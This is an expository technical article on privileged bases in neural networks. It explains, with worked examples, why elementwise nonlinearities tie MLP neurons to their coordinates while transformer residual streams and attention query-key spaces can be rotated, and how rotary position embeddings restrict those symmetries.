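# Privileged Bases in Neural Networks and Their Absence in Transformer Residual Streams

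## What it means for a basis to be privileged

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A layer has a privileged basis when the individual numbers have a significance that arbitrary mixtures of them lack. If a layer has no privileged basis, someone could replace every number with a mixture of all of them and adjust the next layer to match, and the network would compute exactly what it did before. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, contain layers of both kinds. The difference matters to anyone who studies a network one unit at a time or wants to know whether two networks have learned the same units. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reconstruct the algorithms inside trained networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) used the term, and *Toy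 Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) developed the idea.

### Vectors, bases and rotations

Suppose a layer has two units, and on some input their values are 3 and 4. The pair (3, 4) is the layer's activation vector for that input, and it is also a point in the plane, three steps along one axis and four along the other. A basis is a choice of axes, that is, a set of directions whose weighted sums give every vector in exactly one way. The computer stores the network's weights in one basis, here the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the entries of the activation vector in that basis are its coordinates. Other bases can describe the same point geometrically. With the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2 as axes, its entries are 7/√2 ≈ 4.95 and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and the vector's length is still 5.

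An orthogonal matrix makes such a change while keeping all lengths and angles the same. A matrix Q is orthogonal when QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is the transpose of Q and I is the identity matrix, so the transpose undoes Q. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2 rotates the plane clockwise by 45 degrees and sends (3, 4) to about (4.95, 0.71). Reflections are also orthogonal, and the word "rotation" often includes them.

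A permutation only reorders coordinates. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) sends (3, 4) to (4, 3). A signed permutation can also flip signs, as the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) does when it sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3). Both matrices are orthogonal, but each new coordinate is just one of the old ones, possibly negated, whereas the 45-degree turn mixes both old coordinates into each new one. With n coordinates there are n! permutations and 2ⁿ·n! signed permutations (2 and 8 in the plane), but a continuum of rotations.

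### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which starts the residual stream at that token's position. The stream runs through the whole model. Each layer reads a rescaled copy of the stream, produced by a normalization layer, and adds its output to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head multiplies its input by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position, weights earlier positions by how well their keys match the query, and outputs a linear function of the weighted values. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works within a single position. It multiplies its input by one matrix, applies the same scalar function to each entry separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common scalar function is ReLU, which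 replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries just after this function are the block's hidden neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as residual coordinates. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

### Changes of weights that leave the output alone

One way to test whether coordinates matter is to ask which changes to them the rest of the network can compensate for. A function-preserving symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write this condition as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all θ and all x, where θ is the weights, x is the input and g is the change. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) reserves the word "universal" for such symmetries, as distinct from accidental ones, which exist only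 at particular settings of the weights.

The simplest case, which Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) use in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, is a network of two matrices with nothing in between, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Multiply W₁ by any orthogonal matrix O and let the next layer undo it:

W₂O⁻¹ · OW₁x = W₂W₁x.

For example, suppose the inner vector W₁x is (3, 4) and W₂ picks out the first coordinate, so the output is 3. After the 45-degree turn, the inner vector is (4.95, 0.71), the adjusted W₂ is (1/√2, −1/√2), and the output is 7/2 − 1/2 = 3 again. The output is now computed from the difference between two units instead of from one unit, but this changes nothing downstream. Zhao and colleagues show that for this purely linear network any invertible matrix would work as well as an orthogonal one, so even the angles between inner vectors are arbitrary.

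If there is an elementwise function σ between the two matrices, a permutation P still commutes with it, meaning σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), but a general rotation does not.

### Two senses of the term

In the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues defined a privileged basis as one that arises when something in a model's architecture "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions". A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents. They wrote that a transformer's tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations have a privileged basis. The residual stream, queries, keys and values do not, so they saw little sense in looking for "neurons" there. The 2022 paper used a thought experiment to show what it means to lack a privileged basis. If one applies a random invertible matrix to a word embedding and its inverse to the weights that follow, the result is an identical model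 with entirely different coordinates.

The 2021 definition links a cause, the architecture, to an effect, the alignment of features. It helps to name the two separately. A basis is *privileged by architecture* when the network's operations single it out, so that a general rotation is not a function-preserving symmetry. This can be determined from the architecture alone, before training. Trained activations are *basis-aligned* when their statistics along the coordinates differ from their statistics along random directions, which only measurement can show. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) makes a similar distinction. An elementwise tanh privileges the coordinates whatever the weights are, and the method tests whether a trained network's activations cluster around them.

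A small network from *Toy Models of Superposition* shows how an architecture can privilege a basis without any features aligning with it. The network compresses a list of features, each between 0 and 1, into a smaller hidden layer h = ReLU(Wx + c) and then reconstructs the list from h. Because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, a general rotation is not a symmetry of this architecture. But Elhage and colleagues found that when the hidden layer has a bias c, training makes the biases positive and shifts the hidden neurons into the range where ReLU does nothing, so h = Wx + c. Replacing W with OW for any rotation O then leaves the reconstruction of every input unchanged, provided c is large enough to keep every entry positive and the output bias is corrected for the shift. Almost any O spreads each feature across all the hidden neurons, so a network with no alignment can have exactly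 the same loss as an aligned one. This freedom to rotate is accidental in the sense of *Interfaces and Modules*, since it disappears as soon as the weights let some entry fall below zero.

A real transformer provides an example of alignment without architectural privilege. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a model with 200 million parameters and changed its normalization to treat all directions alike. They then multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by a random orthogonal matrix or its transpose. The baseline model's loss was about 3.02 nats (the unit of prediction error when using natural logarithms), and the rotations changed it by less than a change of random seed does. The forward computation therefore favoured no basis. Yet the trained model's activations, in the coordinates as stored, had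 much heavier tails than they would have in a random basis, which is a sign of a few outlier dimensions with extreme values. Something during training had therefore singled out those coordinates. The 2021 argument was correct that the architecture could be rotated, but it does not follow that the coordinates are of no interest.

Neither property implies that a coordinate stands for a human concept. In another toy experiment from the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with one ReLU layer to output the absolute value of each input feature. With 3 features and 6 hidden neurons, every neuron represented the positive or negative side of a single feature. With 100 features, each absent most of the time, and only 40 neurons, many neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several features. The ReLU privileges the basis equally in both cases. In *Partially canonical axes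 in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that a privileged axis need not encode a single feature. They test whether one unit carries more information about some target than a random direction does, which can easily be true of a polysemantic unit. Concepts can also be represented without privileged coordinates. In word embeddings, for example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a usable gender direction that is spread across all the coordinates.

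### Whether unit 17 is unit 203

Someone comparing two networks may want to know whether unit 17 in one corresponds to unit 203 in the other. The question's meaning depends on where the units are in each network.

Shuffling the hidden neurons of one MLP block in a copy of a network, along with their weights, does not change the function the copy computes. Unit 17 of the original may become unit 203 of the copy, but it keeps its meaning under the new, arbitrary index, so a search over permutations will find it. Rotating the copy's residual stream instead also preserves the function, if the model's normalization permits the rotation, but coordinate 17 of the original becomes a mixture of all the copy's coordinates. A search over permutations would still report a best match, but that match would be meaningless. Residual coordinates can be matched meaningfully between two networks only if training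 aligned both networks with their coordinates in corresponding ways.

A hidden neuron may also lack a unique counterpart in another network that computes the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the ways to change a network with one hidden layer without changing its function: relabelling neurons, duplicating them, rescaling them, or adding neurons whose contributions cancel. For instance, if unit 17 has an outgoing weight of 3, it can be replaced by two neurons with identical activations and outgoing weights of 1 and 2, both equally good counterparts of the original. With enough spare neurons, two networks can compute exactly the same function even though the patterns of similarity among their hidden activations for different inputs are nearly uncorrelated.

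Separately trained networks do not compute exactly the same function, so the question is how closely their neurons match. Brown and colleagues first confirmed that the basis of a hidden layer matters. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and rotated one layer's values just before the nonlinearity. They then froze that layer and retrained the later ones. They repeated this layer by layer, and retraining could not undo the damage, which was about as bad as leaving the frozen layers untrained. Next, they trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks from different random starting points and looked for the permutation that best matched their neurons. Widening the networks up to 32-fold hardly changed the quality of the best match, and at all but the narrowest widths two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. They concluded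 that training does not lead to a unique basis.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) finds, for the same architecture and images, that networks from different seeds agree significantly better in their stored coordinates than in an arbitrary basis, and that the agreement falls steadily as one rotates away from those coordinates. This is compatible with the result from Brown and colleagues, though it looks like the opposite, because the baselines differ. *Soft Matching Distance* compares the stored coordinates with rotated ones, whereas Brown and colleagues measure how close the networks come to being permutations of each other, with untrained networks as a reference. Units can resemble each other more than random mixtures do and still have no one-to-one partners. de Varda and colleagues find a similar pattern in the residual streams of language models, where the stored coordinates match across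 models slightly but consistently better than rotated ones but fall well short of the best rotation. A correlation between unit 17 and unit 203 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what score the best-matching direction in a randomly rotated copy would have reached.

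## How elementwise nonlinearities tie hidden neurons to their coordinates

An MLP block computes W₂f(W₁x + b), where f is its elementwise function. Suppose someone multiplies W₁ and b by an invertible matrix A, so that the vector entering f changes from z to Az. The next matrix can compensate for every input if there is an invertible matrix B with

f(Az) = B f(z) for every z,

because replacing W₂ with W₂B⁻¹ then cancels B. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all such matrices A the intertwiner group of f. They prove that one can pick a matrix from this group for each hidden layer of a deep network, adjust the weights accordingly, and get the same function. The smaller the group, the more tightly f ties the computation to individual coordinates.

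### Rotating before and after a ReLU

For two hidden neurons, let f = ReLU and z = (1, −1), and let A be the counterclockwise rotation by 45 degrees, with rows (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2. Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the result has length 1.41. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating that gives (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. The results differ, so B = A does not work.

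No other B works either. ReLU maps both (1, −1) and (1, 0) to (1, 0), so Bf(z) is the same for the two inputs whatever B is. But rotating first and then applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0) for (1, −1) and (0.71, 0.71) for (1, 0), so B would have to map (1, 0) to two different vectors, which no matrix can do.

### Which changes each function permits

Godfrey and colleagues show that nearly every nonlinear f has this problem. They assume only that f is neither constant nor linear and has a derivative at all but finitely many points. Differentiating f(Az) = Bf(z) with respect to the coordinate zⱼ gives, for each row i,

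f′(Σₖ aᵢₖzₖ) · aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ · f′(zⱼ).

Suppose row i of A had nonzero entries in two columns, j and k. If we fix zⱼ at a value where f′(zⱼ) is not zero and vary zₖ, the right side stays constant but the left side changes, because the slope of a nonlinear function varies. Each row of A can therefore have only one nonzero entry. Since A is invertible, these entries lie in different columns, so A is the product of a permutation matrix and a diagonal matrix.

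A matrix of this shape is orthogonal only if its nonzero entries are 1 or −1, which makes it a signed permutation. This rules out any rotation that mixes two neurons, whichever nonlinearity the block uses. The nonlinearities differ only in which factors λ can scale a single neuron. A factor λ is allowed if some μ satisfies f(λz) = μf(z) for all z. Godfrey and colleagues derive the cases in the table below, except for tanh and sine, which come from *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024).

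| Function f | Factors λ for one neuron | Permitted matrices A | Matching B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (no nonlinearity) | any nonzero number | all invertible matrices | A |
| GELU | 1 | permutations | A |
| ReLU | any positive number | permutations with positive scaling | A |
| tanh, sine | 1 and −1 | signed permutations | A |
| Power zᵈ, d ≥ 2 | any nonzero number | permutations with nonzero scaling | A with each entry raised to the power d |

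ReLU permits positive factors because ReLU(λz) = λReLU(z) when λ > 0. Negative factors fail because, for negative z, ReLU(−z) is positive while ReLU(z) is zero. GELU, which is common in language models, resembles a smoothed ReLU but permits no factor other than 1. It is defined as zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so scaling by λ would require the ratio Φ(λz)/Φ(z) to be the same for all z. For positive λ, the ratio approaches 1 as z grows, so it would have to be 1 everywhere, which forces λ = 1. For negative λ, the ratio can't be constant because the numerator falls as z grows while the denominator rises. Godfrey and colleagues also found that, for standard normal inputs and large λ, the typical gap between GELU(λz) and λGELU(z) is about 0.127λ, or 13% of the typical size of λz.

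For tanh, sign flips work because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, traces the study of these symmetries to Hecht-Nielsen, who described the permutations in 1990, and to Sussmann, who treated tanh networks with one hidden layer in 1992. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) contains a version of Sussmann's result. If two weight settings without redundant neurons compute the same function, they have the same number of neurons and differ only by a permutation and sign flips. This is stronger than the intertwiner calculation because it covers every change of the weights, not only those made by a pair of matrices A and B.

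The condition f(Az) = Bf(z) can also miss a symmetry, because it doesn't allow for an added constant. For the sigmoid, it permits only permutations. But sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), so flipping the sign of a neuron's input changes its output only by a sign and a constant. The next layer can absorb both by adjusting its weights and bias, as *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) points out.

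Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort a transformer's components into four symmetry classes:

| Class | Components listed |
|---|---|
| Permutation | GELU, sigmoid, softmax, tanh |
| Semi-permutation | ReLU, LayerNorm, multi-head attention |
| Orthogonal | RMSNorm |
| Invertible | linear layers |

For elementwise functions, this classification is coarser than that of Godfrey and colleagues. It lists tanh under plain permutations, which leaves out the sign flips that tanh also permits. "Semi-permutation" refers to the fact that ReLU(z) = ReLU(αz) + ReLU((1 − α)z) for any α between 0 and 1, so one can split a neuron into two whose incoming weights are α and 1 − α times the original ones. Splitting requires a wider layer, and if the width stays the same, the definition allows only ordinary permutations. The class therefore excludes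 the positive rescaling that ReLU also permits.

That rescaling singles out the coordinate axes. Godfrey and colleagues prove that if every matrix in ReLU's group maps a finite set of rays (half-lines that start at the origin) to itself, each ray in the set lies along a coordinate axis. Scaling the first neuron by t, for instance, moves the diagonal ray through (1, 1) to the ray through (t, 1), and every t gives a different ray. The symmetries of a ReLU layer are therefore enough to determine its axes. Permutations alone would not be enough, since they also preserve the direction (1, 1, …, 1).

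Godfrey and colleagues checked the theory on a five-layer image classifier with about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the same kind of retraining test as Brown, Vyas and Bansal. The network lost significantly less accuracy when they changed the frozen layer by a permutation with random positive scaling than when they used a random rotation. Later layers thus adapt much better to a change of weights that moves and rescales neurons without mixing them.

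### Gated blocks

Many recent language models, including Llama, use a gated block in place of the plain MLP block. The version called SwiGLU computes

W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z) is a smooth function similar to GELU. Each hidden neuron is thus the product of a gate value and a value from the linear branch W_up x.

*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows that permuting the neurons of SwiGLU and other gated blocks preserves the function if both branches and the columns of W_down are permuted together. One can also multiply the linear branch by any invertible diagonal matrix and undo this in W_down, according to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026). The diagonal entries can be negative, so this includes sign flips. For example,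 a neuron with gate value 2, linear value 3 and outgoing weight 0.5 has activation 6 and contributes 3 to the output. Flipping the signs of the linear value and the outgoing weight changes the activation to −6, but the contribution is still 3. The gate branch can't be rescaled this way because SiLU(cz) is not c · SiLU(z), as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes.

Rotating the linear branch would change the layer's output, even though no nonlinearity acts on that branch directly. The gate multiplies each of the branch's coordinates by a different factor, and these factors change from input to input, so no fixed W_down could undo the rotation.

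The axes are therefore privileged in all of these blocks, but the sign and size of an activation are not always meaningful. In a GELU block, the activation function fixes both. In a ReLU block, it fixes the sign, but the size depends on how scale is arbitrarily split between the incoming and outgoing weights. In a SwiGLU block, both are arbitrary, so a neuron that is strongly negative on French text in one network may correspond to one that is strongly positive on the same text in another.

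### Why features land on neurons, and why they share them

Rotating a hidden layer changes what the block computes, but this alone does not explain why training would put a useful property of the input on a single neuron. Training would do so because the nonlinearity acts on one coordinate at a time. The best way to compute a nonlinear function of one feature is therefore to give that feature its own coordinate.

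The absolute-value task that Elhage and colleagues gave their toy networks is an example. A block with four ReLU neurons must output |x₁| and |x₂|. Since |x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁), and likewise for |x₂|, the block succeeds if its neurons hold the positive and negative sides of the two features. Suppose they instead hold the positive and negative sides of the 45-degree mixtures (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Each neuron then takes the value 0.71 once and 0 once over the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and does the same over (0, 1) and (0, −1). Any weighted sum of the neurons therefore has the same total over both pairs. But |x₁| totals 2 over the first pair and 0 over the second, so no choice of W₂ can produce it. Training to reduce the error will push the neurons back towards the features.

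This pressure exists only if the task needs the nonlinearity. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained only to reproduce their input used positive biases to avoid the ReLU's nonlinearity, as described above. Networks without biases but with enough features imitated a bias by averaging over many features.

Even when the nonlinearity is needed, a layer may have fewer neurons than there are useful features. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature its own combination of neurons. For example, four neurons form six different pairs, so six features can each activate a different pair, with value 1 on both neurons. The feature on neurons 1 and 2 can be read off by computing (h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)/2 and applying a ReLU. The result is 1 if only that feature is active, and 0 if the only active feature shares one neuron with it. The feature on neurons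 3 and 4 gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. All six features are readable from four neurons as long as only one is active at a time. When two are active, the readout fails only if their pairs share no neuron, because they then cancel each other. If features are rarely active together, such errors are rare, and the benefit of storing extra features outweighs them.

Each neuron in this example is polysemantic because it responds to three features. The neurons are still the natural units for describing the code, since each feature uses exactly two of them, whereas in a randomly rotated basis each feature would involve all four coordinates.

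*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports evidence that language models combine superposition with a meaningful neuron basis. It uses probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. Individual neurons were better predictors than random linear combinations of neurons, and probes generally had lower error in the neuron basis than in a random one. Superposition also requires more features than neurons, and the evidence for this is less direct. The paper argues that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and likely stores information about more people than that. This is plausible, but a model could represent a person by combining features for a first name and a surname, so it may not need a separate feature for each person.

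### Rotating a trained layer

The best-known test of whether trained neurons are special is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which predates this work on language models. Earlier research on image classifiers had found no difference in interpretability between individual units and random combinations of them. *Network Dissection* tested this quantitatively, using images labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, ranging from colours to objects and scenes. For each unit, it marked the image regions where the unit's activation was in the top 0.5% of its values, then compared them with the regions labelled with each concept. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the intersection of the two sets of regions had more than 4% of the area of their union. A layer's score was the number of different concepts it had detectors for.

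They applied this to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained to recognise types of places. After they multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations produced smaller drops. The next layer can exactly undo a rotation of this layer's output, so the network's classifications need not change. The result is therefore evidence that the trained activations align with the basis, and it shows that equally useful representations can differ greatly in how interpretable their units are. The count excludes units tuned to anything outside the list of labelled concepts. In the longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the rotation on AlexNets trained on two other image collections,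 and interpretability again fell significantly.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test in 2022 to find out whether the nonlinearity was responsible. They compared three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: a standard ResNet-50, whose residual blocks end in a ReLU; a ResNet-50 without that final ReLU; and ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at the end of its blocks. In the standard ResNet, the share of interpretable units fell with rotation, as it had in AlexNet. It stayed level in the modified ResNet and rose in ConvNeXt.

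The contrast between the two ResNets supports the view that the ReLU aligns features with neurons, though the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified network themselves but used existing weights for the standard one. The networks without the ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so their share of interpretable units had less room to fall. If a layer's coordinates have no special role, that share should stay level when the basis changes. The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to explain, because it means that the stored coordinates matched human concepts less well than random directions did.

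## Why the residual stream and attention heads can be rotated

An elementwise function sits between the matrix that writes a hidden neuron and the matrix that reads it, which ties the neuron to its coordinate. No such function acts on the residual stream, or on the queries, keys and values inside an attention head. Apart from normalization, only matrices write and read these vectors, so the matrices that read them can undo any change of basis in the matrices that write them.

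### Reading from and writing to the stream

Let x be the stream at one token position. A layer reads it through a matrix W_in, does something with the result, and adds its output through a matrix W_out:

x_new = x + W_out g(W_in x).

Here g stands for everything in between. In an MLP block it is the elementwise function, and in an attention layer it also takes in what the layer reads at earlier positions. The embedding matrix E makes the first write, and the unembedding matrix U makes the last read. Now pick any invertible matrix R and change the weights as follows:

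E → RE, W_out → RW_out, W_in → W_inR⁻¹, U → UR⁻¹.

The stream now starts as Rx instead of x. The first layer computes W_inR⁻¹Rx = W_in x, as before, so its hidden neurons, queries, keys and attention weights all keep their values. The layer then adds RW_out g(W_in x), which makes the stream Rx + RW_out g(W_in x) = Rx_new. The next layer therefore receives R times its old input, and the same argument applies to it and every later layer. At the end, UR⁻¹ cancels R, so the scores are unchanged. Biases inside a layer stay as they are. R also multiplies any bias that a layer adds to the stream and the position vectors that some models add to the embeddings, because these are writes to the stream too.

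Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) write this out in *ARO* for each matrix of a standard transformer. The query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrix read from the residual stream, while the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix write to it. The paper takes the result from research on quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision.

Suppose, for example, that a stream has two coordinates and there is one ReLU neuron. Let R have rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), so that it rotates vectors clockwise by about 53 degrees.

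| Quantity | Original | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stream after the embedding | (1, 2) | (2.2, 0.4) |
| Neuron's reading weights | (1, 1) | (1.4, −0.2) |
| Neuron's activation | 3 | 3 |
| Neuron's writing weights | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Stream after the neuron's output | (1, 5) | (4.6, 2.2) |
| Unembedding weights of one token | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Score of that token | 5 | 5 |

In the original, the neuron writes only to the second coordinate, and the token's score depends only on that coordinate. In the copy, the neuron writes to both coordinates and the score depends on both, but the activation and the score are the same as in the original.

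The reading and writing weights in this table change in the same way only because R is a rotation. If R doubles every vector, it doubles the writing weights and halves the reading weights. This difference matters when researchers compare linear probes with steering vectors, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A linear probe uses a weight vector w to read a property from the stream, while researchers add a steering vector v to the stream to change the model's behaviour. Both vectors have the same number of entries, and researchers often compare them by their cosine. Under R, v becomes Rv but w becomes (R⁻¹)ᵀw. Their dot product stays the same for every invertible R, but their cosine is guaranteed to stay the same only if R is a rotation, possibly combined with a uniform scaling.

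All layers must use the same R because they all add into the same vector. If one layer used a different matrix S, the stream would be Rx + Sy, where x is the original stream before that layer and y is the layer's original output. A later layer would then need a matrix M with M(Rx + Sy) = x + y. If x and y vary independently, this requires MR = I and MSy = y, so Sy must equal Ry for every y the layer writes. In the example, leaving the neuron's writing weights at (0, 1) while rotating everything else would give a stream of (2.2, 3.4) and a score of 3.8 instead of 5. Gong and colleagues observe that the constraint comes from the addition. In a plain chain of layers, where each output replaces the previous vector, every boundary between layers could have its own R.

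They also ran a small test on a randomly initialized transformer with about 1 million parameters, measuring the largest change in its predicted next-token distribution. One shared rotation caused essentially no change. A separate random rotation for each matrix caused a significant change, though a moderate one compared with separate transformations of other kinds. This moderate effect is little evidence about trained models, because rotating each matrix of random weights separately mostly produces another random model. In a trained model, the layers have learned to use the same directions for the same information, and separate rotations would destroy that match.

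Theus and colleagues point out that R can also be a tall matrix with orthonormal columns, since its transpose undoes it. Such a matrix can place a model's residual stream inside a wider one without changing the function the model computes. Normalization layers restrict the choice of R.

### Two changes of basis in every head

With the query q = W_Q x at the current position and the key k = W_K x′ at an earlier one, an attention head's score is, up to a constant factor,

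qᵀk = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)x′.

The softmax function turns the scores for one query into positive attention weights that sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to sum the value vectors W_V x′ and multiplies the result by its output matrix W_O. Since the attention weights are single numbers, W_O can move inside the sum, so each earlier position contributes its attention weight times W_O W_V x′.

The head's function thus depends on its four matrices only through two products, W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V. For any invertible matrices A and B with as many rows as the head has coordinates, the changes

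W_Q → AW_Q, W_K → (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K

W_V → BW_V, W_O → W_O B⁻¹

leave both products as they were. Softmax is nonlinear, but this does not matter for A, because softmax receives the finished score and never the separate coordinates of the query or the key. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, derive the same result with biases included, which change along with their matrices. They consider only rotations, although the algebra works for any invertible matrix.

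A and B can be chosen separately for each head in every layer, and these choices don't affect the residual stream. A and B can be combined with any R, so a head's query matrix can become AW_QR⁻¹, where R is the same throughout the model.

For example, let q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), so the score is 5. Let A double the first coordinate of the query and halve the second. The key changes in the opposite way, so q becomes (2, 1), k becomes (1.5, 2), and the score is still 5. However, the cosine between the two vectors rises from 0.71 to 0.89, and the key gets shorter. Lengths and angles inside a head therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. The separate query and key matrices are arbitrary in the same way. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging the query matrices and the key matrices separately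 across two functionally identical heads can produce a head with different scores.

Yao and colleagues raise this point against explanations of KeyDiff, a method for saving memory during text generation. A language model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and KeyDiff uses the cosines between keys to select which tokens to discard. Two copies of a model that differ only in A compute the same function, yet KeyDiff may discard different tokens in each. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works in practice. They propose measuring the distance between two keys by the average squared change in score when one replaces the other, taken over the queries that actually occur. This distance depends only on scores, so it is the same for every A.

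Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the actual model. But they argue that this fact is about the weights and the training procedure together, so a researcher who wants to make a more general claim must show that the geometry recurs across seeds and training runs. It could well recur, since training may favour a geometry that the model's function doesn't require.

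### Whether a head has any other freedom

The order of the heads is also arbitrary, because the layer adds up their outputs. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem about attention layers without biases. For almost all weights, if two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads and differ only in the order of the heads and in one A and one B per head. The theorem assumes that all matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product. The second assumption excludes a symmetry that Theus and colleagues describe, in which one head becomes two heads with identical attention weights whose outputs add up to the original head's output. The theorem covers only a single layer, and according to Tran and colleagues, nobody has yet characterized all symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

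Biases give another way to change attention's parameters without changing its output. Adding a constant vector c to every key adds the same number, qᵀc, to all scores of a given query, and softmax's output stays the same when the same number is added to all its inputs. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, proves that some bias terms in attention therefore have no effect.

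Morrow also counts how many query and key weights are redundant. If the stream has d coordinates and a head has dₕ, the two matrices together have 2d·dₕ weights, and the choice of A accounts for dₕ² of them. With a single head as wide as the stream, half of these weights are redundant. With H heads of width d/H, the share falls to 1/(2H), or about 1.6% for 32 heads. So the freedom to choose A makes the coordinates arbitrary without wasting much of the model's capacity.

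Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. Morrow notes that query heads that share a key must also share A, because only one transformation can be applied to that key. *GaugeQuant* (2026) gives the corresponding result for values. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads therefore has 8 independent choices of A and 8 of B.

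### What rotary position embeddings leave

The scores so far depend on the content of two positions but not on where they are. The original transformer added position vectors to the embeddings. These are ordinary writes to the stream, and Tran and colleagues confirm that they leave the symmetries of a head intact. Most recent language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Every pair has its own frequency, meaning the angle it turns per token. Let T_m be the matrix that makes these turns at position m. The score between a query at position m and a key at position n is then

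(T_m q)ᵀ(T_n k) = qᵀT_{n−m}k,

which depends on the distance between the two positions.

Because T_{n−m} now stands between the query and the key, most choices of A no longer cancel. In the earlier example, suppose the two coordinates form one pair and the distance between the tokens gives a quarter turn counterclockwise. The key (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), so the original score is 5. In the copy, the key (1.5, 2) becomes (−2, 1.5), so the score is −2.5.

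To find which transformations still preserve the attention scores, let A act on queries and C on keys. Every score stays the same if AᵀT_τC = T_τ for every distance τ. At distance zero, T₀ is the identity, so C must be (A⁻¹)ᵀ, as before. Substituting this back shows that C must also commute with every T_τ (T_τC = CT_τ).

If each pair of coordinates is written as one complex number, the turn T_τ multiplies the j-th number by e^{iτθⱼ}, where θⱼ is its frequency. If C moved part of pair k into pair j, turning before the move would give the factor e^{iτθₖ} and turning after it would give e^{iτθⱼ}. The two factors match at every distance only if the frequencies are equal, so C can't mix pairs with different frequencies. Within a pair, C can multiply by a fixed complex number, which rotates and scales the pair. It can't reflect the pair, because a reflection reverses the direction of the turn.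 Yao and colleagues and Tran and colleagues both conclude that each pair of the key may rotate by any angle and scale by any positive factor, as long as the same pair of the query rotates by the same angle and scales by the inverse factor.

This leaves two free numbers per pair, or dₕ in total, instead of dₕ². For a head with 128 coordinates, that is 128 instead of 16,384. Tran and colleagues prove that, for almost all weights, the only other changes possible are reordering the heads and changing the basis of the values. C could mix pairs that had the same frequency, but the standard frequencies all differ.

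RoPE therefore singles out planes but not axes within them. Query coordinate 17 still has no meaning by itself, although the plane it belongs to does, and flipping the coordinate's sign alone would change the function. Unlike a hidden neuron, the plane has a fixed index because its frequency identifies it. Once heads have been matched, the fifth coordinate pair in one network corresponds to the fifth pair in any other with the same frequencies. Lengths and cosines of whole keys remain arbitrary because each pair can scale by a different factor.

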